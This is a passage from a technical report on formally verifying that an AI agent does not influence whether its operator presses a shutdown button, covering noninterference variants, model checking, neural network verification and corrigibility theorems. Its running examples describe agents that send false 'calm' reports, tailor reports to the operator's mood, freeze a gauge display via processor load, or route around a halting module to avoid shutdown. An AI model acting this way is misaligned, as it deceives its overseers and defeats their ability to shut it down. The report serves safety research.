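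The formula for button noninterference requires any two traces with the same fault to agree on the button. Traces a and a′ disagree even though the agent sent the same report in both, so the formula counts the operator's free choice as influence by the agent. With this operator, Candid produces a and a′, Soother produces c and c′, and Mute, which never reports, produces a similar pair, so the formula rejects all three. A program can pass with this operator only by taking the decision away from them, for example by jamming the button on every run.

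Security researchers met the same difficulty with systems whose outputs vary for reasons unrelated to any secret. McCullough proposed a weaker requirement for them, *generalized noninterference*, which Clarkson and Schneider state in a version by McLean. For any two traces t₁ and t₂ of the system, there must be a third with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. For the button, with conditions settled at the start, this becomes

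∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. (fault<sub>π</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π′</sub>) → G ((fault<sub>π″</sub> ↔ fault<sub>π</sub>) ∧ (report<sub>π″</sub> = report<sub>π</sub>) ∧ (press<sub>π″</sub> ↔ press<sub>π′</sub>)).

The third trace must combine the report from the first with the button from the second. For a and c, the third trace is a′, which has "alarm" with the button unpressed. For c and a, it is c′, which has "calm" with the button pressed. Every other pair also has a match, so the four traces satisfy the requirement. Soother's two traces satisfy it as well, since they share a report and the second trace of any pair can serve as the third. Any program that can only send reports also satisfies it, whatever it sends, because the model assumes that the operator may make either decision after any report.

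Generalized noninterference still rules out some physical interference. If an agent jams the button on some runs and leaves it alone on others, no trace combines the jamming with a press, so the program violates the requirement. But a program that jams the button on every run satisfies it.

### Refinement can destroy the guarantee

Programmers often start with a loose description of a system and make it more specific by removing some of its possible traces, which is called *refinement*. An analyst refines the operator model in the same way after learning how the operator decides. Refinement preserves trace properties, because if T ⊆ P and T′ ⊆ T, then T′ ⊆ P. A proof that a program halts on every press therefore still holds when a particular person controls the button.

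Clarkson and Schneider show that a hyperproperty can hold for a system but fail for a refinement of it. Their system nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the value of h, so they don't depend on the secret. One refinement of this system always outputs h. It adds no new behaviour, but anyone who sees its output learns the secret.

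The system whose operator may do anything has a refinement of the same kind. Suppose the actual operator presses after "alarm" and not after "calm". Removing a′ and c′ leaves the system {a, c}. Generalized noninterference requires a trace with the report from a and the button from c. That trace was a′, so the smaller system violates the requirement that the larger one satisfied. The original proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the actual operator.

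Refinement preserves exactly the *subset-closed* hyperproperties, which are those that hold for every subset of any system that satisfies them. Lifts of trace properties are subset-closed, and Clarkson and Schneider prove that all safety hyperproperties are too. Button noninterference is subset-closed because it restricts pairs of traces, and any pair in the smaller system was already in the larger one. Generalized noninterference isn't, because it requires certain traces to exist, and refinement may remove them.

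Changing the formula cannot solve this. If a requirement survives refinement and accepts the full set of four traces, it must also accept the subset {a, c}. A requirement therefore cannot survive refinement if it accepts the operator who may do anything but rejects the operator whose every press depends on the report.

One response is to redefine refinement. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* developed "pop-refinement", in which a specification describes a set of permitted programs and each step narrows that set. No step removes traces from a program, so the final program keeps every requirement in the first specification, including hyperproperties. For the button, each candidate would be a program together with an operator. A specification that included generalized noninterference would exclude {a, c} from the start. This preserves the requirement through the designer's own steps,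 since designers choose which program to build, but they usually can't choose how the person on duty will decide.

Another response is to settle the free choices before comparing runs. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, does this with a list, written before the program starts, that determines how each free choice turns out. Both runs use the same list. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their lists cannot represent choices that depend on what happens during a run. A list of presses would therefore not suit the button, because it would describe an operator who decides before reading the report. For the button, the list should contain rules for whether the operator presses after each report. With two possible reports, there are four such rules for a fault.

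| Rule | After "alarm" | After "calm" | Traces | Same decision after both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never presses | no press | no press | a′, c | yes |
| always presses | press | press | a, c′ | yes |
| believer | press | no press | a, c | no |
| contrarian | no press | press | a′, c′ | no |

Comparing the reports under one rule at a time gives the right verdicts. The table also shows why the four traces were of so little use. An operator who sometimes follows the rule "never press" and sometimes "always press" produces all four, although the report makes no difference to what they do. The same four traces come from an operator who alternates between believer and contrarian, and under either of those rules the report determines whether they press.

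### Strategies

An operator's decision can also depend on what happened earlier. A *strategy* is a function from everything a person or program has seen so far to its next action. Suppose an operator presses the button after an alarm, restarts the machine the next morning, and ignores all alarms after two false ones. Conditions are normal on Monday and Tuesday, and there is a fault on Wednesday. Candid reports "calm", "calm" and "alarm", so the operator presses on Wednesday. Another program reports "alarm" on all three days, so the operator presses on Monday and Tuesday but ignores the real alarm on Wednesday.

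Both programs send the same true report on Wednesday, so comparing that day's reports doesn't reveal the influence, which comes from the two earlier false alarms. For an operator with a strategy, non-influence means the button's whole history stays the same, whatever the agent does from the start.

The agent can also have a strategy, choosing each report after watching the operator. This makes no difference if the operator's strategy is fixed and nothing else is random. Clark and Hunt (2008), in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, prove that checking fixed sequences of inputs is enough for deterministic systems. Intuitively, a sender could work out all the system's responses in advance and choose its inputs accordingly.

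Generalized noninterference can hold even when the agent prevents every press, if the operator varies unpredictably and the agent can see how. Suppose the operator is a believer on some mornings and a contrarian on others. The believer presses the button only after the agent reports "alarm". The contrarian presses only after "calm", because he suspects that "calm" hides something and takes "alarm" as a sign that the agent is handling the problem. If the agent has to report before it learns which kind of operator it has that day, it can't control whether he presses. But if the operator's greeting reveals this, the agent can send "calm" to the believer and "alarm" to the contrarian, and the button is never pressed. Generalized noninterference still holds because a press and no press are both possible after either report.

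This example adapts one that Wittbold and Johnson (1990) used in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems* to argue against definitions that protect only a user's inputs. In the version that Clark and Hunt discuss, a program picks an unpredictable bit x, takes a bit y from a sender, and gives a receiver x XOR y, which is 1 when the two bits differ. If the sender sees x only after choosing y, it can't send a message. If it sees x first, it can send any bit m by choosing y = x XOR m, because the receiver then gets m. The two programs differ only in the order of two lines. In the button example, x is the operator's mood (0 for believer, 1 for contrarian), y is the report (0 for "calm", 1 for "alarm"), and an output of 1 is a press.

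Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was *nondeducibility on strategies*. Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, state it as

views(M, σ₁) = views(M, σ₂) for all strategies σ₁ and σ₂ of the sender,

where views(M, σ) is the set of everything the receiver might observe when the sender follows σ in system M. For the button, every strategy of the agent must leave the same set of possible button histories under the same outside conditions. In the example, one strategy leaves only "no press" and its opposite leaves only "press", so the system fails.

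The definition also covers fixed sequences of reports, because sending one is a strategy that ignores everything the agent sees. Cassez and colleagues prove that its requirement is strictly stronger than the corresponding one for fixed inputs when both parties share a clock. An analyst could also expose the influence by treating the operator's mood as an outside condition and comparing only runs with the same mood, but an analyst who had overlooked that the agent can see the mood might have no reason to do this.

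An agent can follow such a strategy without any plan to avoid shutdown. Clark and Hunt describe a website that takes Alice's credit card number and gives her a discount code, which is secretly her card number, encrypted. When she later enters the code, the site decrypts it and sends the number to Bob. What Bob sees is compatible with anything Alice might have typed, but if she enters the code she was given, he gets her number. Similarly, an agent that has only learned which wording keeps each operator content could prevent button presses as effectively as one that set out to prevent them.

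### Press probabilities

Nondeducibility on strategies still depends only on which button histories are possible, so the operator who may do anything satisfies it too. Suppose an operator presses 90% of the time after "alarm" and 10% of the time after "calm". All four traces are possible, and no strategy of the agent can rule out a press or guarantee one. This operator therefore satisfies both generalized noninterference and nondeducibility on strategies, even though the agent's choice of report changes the chance of a press by 80 percentage points.

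O'Neill and colleagues give a program with the same fault. It outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if a secret number is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Either output is possible for any secret, but a single output nearly always reveals whether the number is even. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) gives an example in which Bob types one of n equally likely words and Alice's screen shows it, except that with probability ε a cosmic ray replaces it with a random word. Alice can never be certain what Bob typed. But with a thousand words and ε = 0.01, seeing a word on her screen raises her probability that Bob typed it from 0.001 to about 0.99.

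*Probabilistic noninterference* compares probabilities instead of possibilities. In the form that O'Neill and colleagues base on work by Gray and Syverson, the probability of each public history must be the same whatever strategy the secret user follows. For the button, the requirement is

P(h | σ₁, k) = P(h | σ₂, k)

for all outside conditions k, all strategies σ₁ and σ₂ of the agent, and every button history h. The operator with rates of 90% and 10% fails. One who presses 30% of the time after either report passes, although the formula that compares two traces would reject this operator. A fixed rule is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

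The table gives the verdicts for an agent that may send either report during a fault. The operator's mood is not counted as an outside condition.

| Operator during a fault | Two-trace formula | Generalized noninterference | Nondeducibility on strategies | Probabilistic noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always inspects, then presses | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| presses only after "alarm" | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
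| may do anything | rejects | accepts | accepts | undefined |
| presses 30% of the time after either report | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| presses 90% of the time after "alarm", 10% after "calm" | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| believer or contrarian at even odds, and the agent sees which | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Probabilistic noninterference is still a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider fit it into their framework by recording the probability of each step in the states. An ordinary log doesn't record these probabilities, so two logs are no longer enough to refute the requirement. A run with "alarm" and a press and a run with "calm" and no press could both come from the operator who presses 30% of the time regardless. The probabilities have to come from a model of the operator or from many runs.

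If nobody knows the press rates, the analyst can use a set of possible distributions. Halpern and O'Neill do this for the words Bob types, since a teenager and an adult would choose differently. They require secrecy under each distribution separately. For the button, each operator on the rota would have their own press rates.

Checking each operator separately matters because opposite influences can cancel out. If a believer and a contrarian each cover half the shifts, the overall press rate is 50% after either report, so the average passes the test. Each operator fails when checked alone, because whether they press depends entirely on the report. The average's pass is partly justified if the agent can't tell who is on duty, since its choice of report then doesn't change the chance of a press. But an agent that can tell has complete control of the button, because it can choose its report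 to suit the operator.

### How much influence to tolerate

Exact equality is a strict standard for human behaviour. An operator who presses 31% of the time after "alarm" and 30% after "calm" violates it. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, study requirements with a tolerance ε. One of them says that the probability of reaching a set of states T is "approximately scheduler-independent":

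∀σ₁. ∀σ₂. |P<sup>σ₁</sup>(reach T) − P<sup>σ₂</sup>(reach T)| ≤ ε.

A scheduler is a strategy that makes all the choices the model leaves open. If the open choices are the agent's and T contains the states where the button is down, the formula limits how much the agent's strategy can change the chance of a press. Checking it means subtracting the lowest chance of a press under any strategy from the highest. If the agent sends the operator a single report, and the chance of a press is 90% or 10% depending on which report it sends, the difference is 0.8.

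Schedulers in this model can base their choices on the full state and the whole history of the run. If the state includes the operator's mood, the formula assumes that the agent can see it. With the believer and the contrarian, the highest chance of a press is then 1 and the lowest is 0, even if the real agent cannot tell them apart. The formula can therefore overstate the agent's influence on the button, which makes it a cautious test.

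Without a deadline, the formula makes the opposite error and misses influence on when the operator presses. Suppose a fault persists and the same operator gets a report every day. The first press comes after 1.1 days on average if every report is "alarm", and after 10 days if every report is "calm". But the operator eventually presses with probability 1 in both cases, and under every other strategy too, so the requirement holds even with ε = 0. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a ring of processes that pass tokens to each other. If one process breaks and keeps its token, the ring still reaches a stable state with probability 1, so a check for stability misses the fault. For the button, T should contain only presses before a deadline. By the end of the third day, the operator has pressed with probability 0.999 after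 daily alarms and 0.271 after daily "calm" reports, a difference of about 73 percentage points.

A tolerance on average influence can also hide a large influence in rare cases. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, repeats Smith's objection to measuring leaks by the average amount of information revealed. By that measure, a system can look largely secure even though it reveals an entire secret key one time in eight. Similarly, suppose the trusting operator is on duty and faults occur in one run out of a hundred. Soother and Candid lead to different decisions in every fault and the same decision otherwise, so their press rates differ by one percentage point on average. A tolerance of five points on the average would permit Soother, so the tolerance should apply to each condition separately.

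### Small influences over many rounds

A small tolerance for the agent's influence on each day can allow a large influence over many days. Suppose an operator has a 2% chance of pressing the button on any day, and the agent's reports reduce it to 1%. Over 100 days, the chance that the operator never presses it rises from 13.3% to 36.6%, so a daily influence of one percentage point becomes an influence of about 23 points.

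If the operator forgets each report by the next day, the total influence over n days is at most n times the daily limit. A daily limit of 0.05 percentage points would guarantee at most 5 points over 100 days. This guarantee fails for an operator who remembers, such as the one who ignored alarms after two false ones. One day's report can then affect whether the operator presses the button on many later days, so the limit has to apply to the whole period.

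Mestel studies how the amount of information passing from one party to another grows over many rounds, measured as the logarithm of the number of different histories the receiver might see. In deterministic systems with finitely many states, this amount grows either linearly or logarithmically with the number of rounds. Mestel interprets linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe. Suppose the agent fully controls a button that resets every morning. After 30 days there are 2<sup>30</sup> possible histories, or 30 bits. If the button instead stays down once pressed, there are only 31 possible histories (one for each day it could first be pressed and one for no press), or about 5 bits.

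That second case counts as safe for secrets, but the agent decides whether it is ever shut down. One bit is enough to decide that, so the number of bits is a poor guide to the danger. In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016) propose judging a flow of information by the harm it makes possible. Their example is a bank that identifies customers by their mother's maiden name. Publishing a grandmother's maiden name reveals as much information as publishing the mother's, but doesn't help a thief. They accept a flow if an attacker can do no more harm than in an idealized version of the system that satisfies noninterference.

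Their attacker receives information, whereas the agent sends it, but the idea carries over. With the values used earlier, a normal run is worth 1 to the operator, a run through a fault −10 and a halted machine 0. Reports that make a press 10 percentage points less likely during a fault reduce the operator's expected value by 1, while reports that make a press 10 percentage points more likely in normal conditions reduce it by 0.1. A tolerance based on harm would therefore be ten times stricter during faults. Like the vigilance condition, it requires knowing what is good for the operator. Jamroga and Tabatabaei also count only attacks that are certain to succeed, so a lie that prevents the press nine times out of ten would not count under a direct translation of their test.

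## Proving non-influence and what the proof covers

A proof that an agent does not influence the button has to cover pairs of runs. The invariant method used earlier for halting applies to single runs, but it can handle pairs if one larger program carries out both runs. This construction, called self-composition, turns a comparison between runs into a statement about the states of the combined program.

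### Two runs in one program

Take Soother, the silent reference program Mute, and the careful operator, who inspects the equipment if no report arrives. To compare the two programs:

1. Write down Soother and the operator, using the variables report₁, press₁ and halted₁.
2. Write down Mute and a second copy of the same operator, using report₂, press₂ and halted₂.
3. Let both halves read a single variable, *fault*, which neither can change.
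4. Run the two halves in step with each other.
5. Check that press₁ = press₂ in every state the combined program can reach.

In normal conditions neither half ever has a press. During a fault, the combined program runs as follows.

| After step | report₁ (Soother) | press₁ | report₂ (Mute) | press₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | none | no |
| 1 | "calm" | no | none | no |
| 2 | "calm" | no | none | yes |

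The two halves differ on press after step 2, so press₁ = press₂ is not an invariant and Soother fails. This single run contains the same pair that failed in the earlier product of the two systems. The product becomes a self-composition if the original system begins by choosing which of the two programs to run.

With Candid in place of Soother, press₁ = press₂ holds in every reachable state, but proving it requires a stronger formula. If there is a fault, the first half has sent "calm", the second has sent nothing and neither button is down, the buttons agree but will disagree one step later. The proof has to use the fact that Candid never reaches this state. One formula that works is "press₁ = press₂ and, from step 1 on, report₁ is 'alarm' during a fault and 'calm' otherwise, while report₂ is empty". It holds at the start, and the two programs' rules ensure that step 1 preserves it. In step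 2 the careful operator presses during a fault, whether after an alarm or after silence, and does not press in normal conditions, so the buttons still agree. Step 3 does not change the buttons. The argument for step 2 uses the operator's rule, which the proof that Candid halts does not use.

*Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* applies the same technique to a counter that two processes each try to increase by one. Each process reads the counter, then writes back the value plus one. If they take turns, the counter ends at 2, but if both read it before either writes, it ends at 1. To check whether all runs end with the same value, the specification includes two copies of the system. The model checker, a program that searches all reachable states, then finds a run in which one copy ends at 1 and the other at 2. The specification also has to require that both copies finish, since a copy that stalled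 halfway could be mistaken for one that ended with a different value.

The copies can also run one after the other, as Clarkson and Schneider describe. The second copy uses renamed variables, and the check compares the final values. This works for programs that finish, but if an agent runs indefinitely, the second copy never starts, so the copies have to run in parallel.

### The general theorem

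Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for every k-safety hyperproperty. Write Sᵏ for k copies of a system S running in parallel. Their Theorem 2 states that for every k-safety hyperproperty K there is a safety property K′ such that, for every system S,

S satisfies K if and only if Sᵏ satisfies K′.

A violation of K consists of at most k finite traces. These traces, placed side by side, form the beginning of one trace of Sᵏ, and K′ forbids all such beginnings. Button noninterference is 2-safety, so two copies of S are enough. Robust declassification needs four, because Cecchetti and colleagues formulate it as 4-safety.

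The theorem also implies that if a k-safety requirement holds, some invariant of the combined program can in principle prove it, provided one can express and prove the necessary facts about the program's data.

The method does not cover every hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of the shares across its runs. Showing that a system breaks this rule can take k runs, so no fixed number of copies is enough if the rule has to hold for every k. The method does not cover noninference or generalized noninterference either, because no finite set of logs can refute them.

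Each added copy of the system also makes the search larger. If the system has 1,000 states, two copies can have a million combinations of states, and four copies can have a trillion.

### What model checking costs

A model checker can decide any HyperLTL formula for a finite system, but the amount of computation required depends on the formula's quantifier alternations, which are changes from "for every trace" to "for some trace" or the reverse. Finkbeiner gives this amount in terms of the size of the system.

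| Quantifiers | Example for the button | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| all universal | button noninterference | nondeterministic logarithmic space |
| one alternation | noninference, generalized noninterference | polynomial space |
| two alternations | none in this report | exponential space |
| each further alternation | none in this report | one more exponential |

The problems in the first row can be solved in nondeterministic logarithmic space, where a search stores little more than its current pair of states, and therefore also in polynomial time. Ordinary model checkers can handle these formulas once someone has built the combined program.

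An alternation is hard to check because the checker has to look for a run that has no partner. It first builds an automaton, an abstract machine, that accepts exactly the runs with a partner. It then has to complement this automaton, so that it accepts exactly the runs without one, and this can make the automaton exponentially larger. Systems whose runs never return to an earlier state are easier, because any HyperLTL formula can be checked on them in polynomial space. Candid and Soother are such systems, since their runs end after three steps.

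Some closely related problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every case:

- Satisfiability asks whether any set of traces meets a formula, which would help to catch contradictory specifications. Finkbeiner reports that this is undecidable for formulas with "for every" followed by "for some", though not for formulas with only universal quantifiers.
- Synthesis asks a computer to construct a program that meets the formula. This is undecidable even with only universal quantifiers, unless the designer limits the program's size.
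- Model checking itself becomes undecidable in some richer logics, including one that lets the compared runs proceed at different speeds.

### Current tools

The older tool MCHyper checks formulas without alternations by self-composition. According to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025), it can handle "for some" only if the user supplies the matching run. HyperQB follows each run up to a fixed number of steps. It finds violations well but usually cannot rule them out unless every run ends within the limit. AutoHyper can decide any HyperLTL formula for a finite system, but it must list the system's states one by one.

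*OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) improves on AutoHyper by leaving values that never change, or that the environment chooses freely, out of this list. On 120 published test problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each on a laptop, it decided 22 that neither of two earlier tools of the same kind could, and missed only one that either of them had solved. Step-limited tools still handle larger systems when a short violation exists.

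In one of Pacheco's examples, three processes compare a secret three-bit PIN with another number, and the question is whether the public result reveals anything about the PIN. Although the PIN has only eight possible values, a full listing has 9,342 states. OmegaHyper reduces this to 731 and finds a leak.

The size of the numbers in a model can also affect how long it takes to check. *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (2025) compares its tool, TAPAAL, with MCHyper on problems about network delays. Multiplying every delay and the limit by 15 or 255 produces an equivalent problem, but it clearly slowed MCHyper, while TAPAAL was almost unaffected. A button model could run into the same slowdown if its designer counted time in milliseconds instead of seconds.

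Finding a violation can be much faster than proving that there is none. On large cases in *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025), a symbolic execution tool, which explores program paths with symbols in place of specific values, found violations in under 30 seconds, while HyperQB and another tool came close to a 30-minute limit or exceeded it. A designer could use symbolic execution to reject a program quickly before attempting a proof.

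People can also write a proof themselves and have a computer check each step, which avoids listing states. *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* mentions that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved noninterference for it. Non-influence proofs are therefore possible for real software, but seL4's developers could read and reason about its code. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights, so proofs about it need other methods.

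### Neural networks

Researchers already verify some 2-safety properties of neural networks. One is global robustness, which requires similar inputs to produce similar outputs everywhere in a given region. For a network N, it says that for all inputs y and ŷ in the region,

if y and ŷ differ by at most ε, then N(y) and N(ŷ) differ by at most δ.

Fairness can take a similar form, such as a requirement that two loan applications differing only in the applicant's sex get the same answer. The comparison that catches Partisan, the program with a hidden goal setting, also has this form. The two inputs would describe the same fault and differ only in what the agent gains by continuing to run, and the network would have to send the same report for both.

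*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) verifies global robustness with two copies of the network. Its method, SABRE, starts with a difference of at most ε between the copies and calculates, layer by layer, how large that difference can become. Because parts of the network are not linear, SABRE uses bounds that are somewhat too wide. If the final bounds stay within δ, the property holds. Otherwise, SABRE picks a pair of inputs that may violate the property and runs the network on both. If they don't violate it, SABRE divides the problem into cases and tries again.

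The choice of cases affects how tightly the proof can limit the output difference. In a tiny example network, dividing on the value of one neuron gave limits of −0.15 and 0.15, while dividing on the difference between the two copies of that neuron gave −0.067 and 0.15. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems with networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, and it solved more of them than the methods they compared it with. SABRE is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a true property.

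A different approach is to choose networks that are easier to check. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) studies networks built from logic gates, which let a standard solver for logical formulas check global robustness and fairness. The paper presents this as a first step and notes that related work on ordinary networks dealt with small image classifiers.

These networks are far simpler than a language model that talks to an operator. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, even for properties of a single input. Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the models in the shutdown-request test by Biyani and colleagues, has 27 billion parameters. Parameters are the weights on connections between neurons, so the two counts are not directly comparable. A language model also applies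 its network again for every token, or piece of a word, that it writes, so a proof about a long conversation would have to cover thousands of these applications in each of two runs, as well as the operator's replies.

### What a completed proof assumes

A proof of button noninterference applies to the real system only if several assumptions hold:

- The operator follows the rule in the model. The proof for Candid and Mute fails if a trusting operator takes over, because that operator ignores silence.
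- The reference program is the right standard. A proof against Mute shows only that the button does what it would have done if the agent had stayed silent.
- The two runs share every outside condition that affects the operator, and share nothing that the agent can change.
- The model has the right timing.
- The model contains every channel through which the agent can affect the operator or the button.

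A designer also has to decide how much an agent may change the timing of a press. HyperLTL compares the two runs at the same step. Suppose the careful operator presses the button one minute after an alarm, but after silence spends ten minutes inspecting the equipment before pressing it. Candid then fails against Mute, because its alarm brings the press forward by nine minutes. A designer who doesn't mind this could require only that both runs eventually have a press, but then an agent could delay a press by a year and still pass. A fixed allowance, such as fifteen minutes, avoids both results and keeps the requirement 2-safety.

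Even a correct proof can fail to rule out influence on the button if the model omits a channel. The operator who always inspects the equipment and presses during every fault is modeled by the rule `press := fault`, so `press` always has the same value in both halves of the combined program. The proof takes one line and covers every program that can only send reports.

Now suppose this operator inspects the equipment by reading a gauge on a screen, and the agent runs on the computer that draws the screen. When the agent keeps the processor busy, the screen freezes on the last reading. The operator would see a fault and press the button if the processor were free, but if the fault develops while the processor is busy, the gauge still shows normal conditions and the operator does not press it. The agent has changed whether the operator presses the button without sending a report, and perhaps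 without any aim involving the button.

The real rule is press := reading, and the reading depends on how the agent uses the processor. Once the model includes this dependence, the two-copy check finds the failing pair. But an analyst has to think of adding the screen to the model, and nothing in the original proof points to it.

A proof of halting also relies on assumptions about hardware. The same busy processor might delay the program's response to a press, but a single log would show that failure as a press followed by a missed deadline. By contrast, the log from the stale gauge case shows only that an operator inspected the equipment, saw a normal reading and left the button alone.

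### Checking a successor before running it

An agent may write a new version of itself, or a helper program, and have to decide whether to run it. Soares and colleagues' fourth desideratum requires such successors to obey shutdown commands too.

To check that a successor halts, the agent needs the successor's code and a description of the button interface, which states where the signal arrives and how soon the program must respond. If a small, separate part of the code handles the signal, and no other part can alter or bypass it, the proof only has to cover that part.

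To check for influence, the agent also needs an operator model and a reference program. For example, with Mute as the reference, a successor that behaves like Soother passes with the trusting operator but fails with the careful one. The agent cannot tell which result applies by reading the code more closely, so a certificate of non-influence should name the operators it covers, and it may no longer hold when a new person takes over.

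One useful check compares the successor with its predecessor and needs no model of the operator. *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* points out that checking whether a refactoring was safe means comparing two programs to see whether they give the same output for the same input. Similarly, if the successor sends the same reports as its predecessor at the same times, and affects the operator in no other way, it gets the same verdict as its predecessor for every operator who follows a fixed rule. This would cover a new version that uses less memory, for example, but not one that is meant to give better reports.

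*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a reason to want a small halting module. Carey studies agents that learn what a human wants from the human's instructions but may have an error in their reward function. In one example, the error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of runs. This lowers the average by 2.5, while the human can gain at most 2 in any run, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does. If the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the human can get an average of 0.9. The safeguard then depends on one simple module, even if the rest of the agent contains errors.

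But the agent can still avoid the module. Carey adds a path around the only state in which the human can order a shutdown. The faulty agent takes this path, so the loss returns and the expected value is negative again. The halting module still works as specified, so an agent that checked a successor only for this module would accept one that takes the detour.

### Separately safe parts

If a successor runs alongside its predecessor instead of replacing it, their halting proofs combine easily. If each program halts when the button is pressed, and neither can interfere with the other's halting module, both halt.

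Agents that are each proven not to influence the button may still influence it together. Suppose an operator inspects the equipment unless two separate agents report "calm". If only one agent runs during a fault, the operator inspects the equipment and presses the button whether that agent reports "calm" or stays silent, so each agent passes when tested alone. If both run during the fault and report "calm", the operator does not inspect the equipment or press the button.

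The separate proofs missed this because each assumed that the other agent was absent. Write r(c, a, b) for the operator's decision in condition c when the agents do a and b. If the first proof shows that a makes no difference for any b, and the second that b makes no difference for any a, then

r(c, a, b) = r(c, a′, b) = r(c, a′, b′),

and the two agents together make no difference either. Two-run noninterference therefore does combine if each proof covers everything the other agent might do. In the example neither agent could pass such a test, because its report matters when the other has sent "calm".

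Even this precaution is not enough for generalized noninterference. McCullough showed that systems can each satisfy that property but violate it once they are connected. For example, suppose a program has a hidden setting, and its operator is either the believer, who presses the button only after "alarm", or the contrarian, who presses it only after "calm". The program learns from the operator's greeting which of the two is on duty and chooses its report accordingly.

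| Hidden setting | Operator on duty | Report | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid a press | believer | "calm" | unpressed |
| avoid a press | contrarian | "alarm" | unpressed |
| get a press | believer | "alarm" | pressed |
| get a press | contrarian | "calm" | pressed |

When the greeting is unpredictable, the program alone can produce either report under either setting, so generalized noninterference holds from the setting to the report. It also holds from the report to the button for the operator alone, as the earlier example showed. But when the greeting connects the two, the setting determines every press, even though an agent that checked the program and the operator separately would approve both.

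### What Nayebi proves about corrigible agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead designs an agent's goals so that safe behaviour follows from them. The five goals are to wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, say nothing false, avoid side effects, and do the task. Each goal has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that the agent never gives up safety to do its task better. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that maximises the weighted combination of these goals always waits for approval, keeps the switch working, and sends no false messages.

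The proof assumes that the goals are specified correctly and that the agent chooses optimally. It rules out Soother's "calm" during a fault, but it does not require Candid's alarm, because an agent that sends nothing says nothing false. In a later version (2026), Nayebi argues that the goal of avoiding side effects blocks true statements that lead people toward irreversible outcomes. How well it does so depends on the baseline for side effects. The 2025 version compares the result of an action with the world before it, while the 2026 version uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

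A second theorem covers many rounds and allows for errors in learning the goals and in planning. It limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. One of its assumptions is very restrictive. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much as an immediate one. The theorem requires three safety margins to be larger than

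2B<sub>max</sub> × γ/(1 − γ),

where B<sub>max</sub> is at least the sum of the first four weights. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, α₄. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B<sub>max</sub> is more than 4α₄. The assumption therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), which means that γ must be below 1/9. Turner and colleagues used 0.996 in their experiments on side effects. The theorem says nothing about agents that plan that far ahead, though they might still behave well.

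Successors are safe in this theorem only because it assumes that the agent copies all five goals into them exactly. Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has altered, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever finishes, which is known as the halting problem. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could check every agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

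The same argument applies to almost any forbidden behaviour, including failing to halt when the button is pressed, so this limit is not specific to hyperproperties. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the point to agents that modify themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a certified safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

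That conclusion is too strong for halting. A designer can keep the halting module fixed, protect it from the rest of the code and let everything else change. The agent's behaviour then continues to develop while the halting proof stays valid. Gumbau Mezquita would rightly count this as a restriction on how freely the system can modify itself, but it may be acceptable. The theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. An agent that checks its successors can still refuse any program it cannot verify, although it will sometimes refuse a safe one.

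Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict agents to a class that a checker can always handle, and proposes checking only a limited number of steps instead. According to the final result, a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. This seems too strong as stated. An agent could pick random true/false values for 100 variables and misbehave only if they satisfy a certain logical formula. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when no values satisfy the formula, and computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can decide this in general. If exactly one combination satisfies the formula, the agent misbehaves about once in 10³⁰ runs, too rarely for any realistic number of test runs to reveal. Sampling can show only that violations are probably rarer than some chosen rate, not that they never happen.

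## Testing and monitoring for influence

Language models are too large for the proofs described so far, so anyone who wants to know whether a model influences its shutdown button has to observe it in use or experiment on it.

### What a deployment log leaves open

Suppose Soother works with one operator for a year in which there are 50 faults. For each fault, the log shows a "calm" report and no press. Like the single trace in the guessing game, this log fits both a trusting operator and one who never presses the button. Another year of logs would not show which kind the operator is, because Soother never varies its report.

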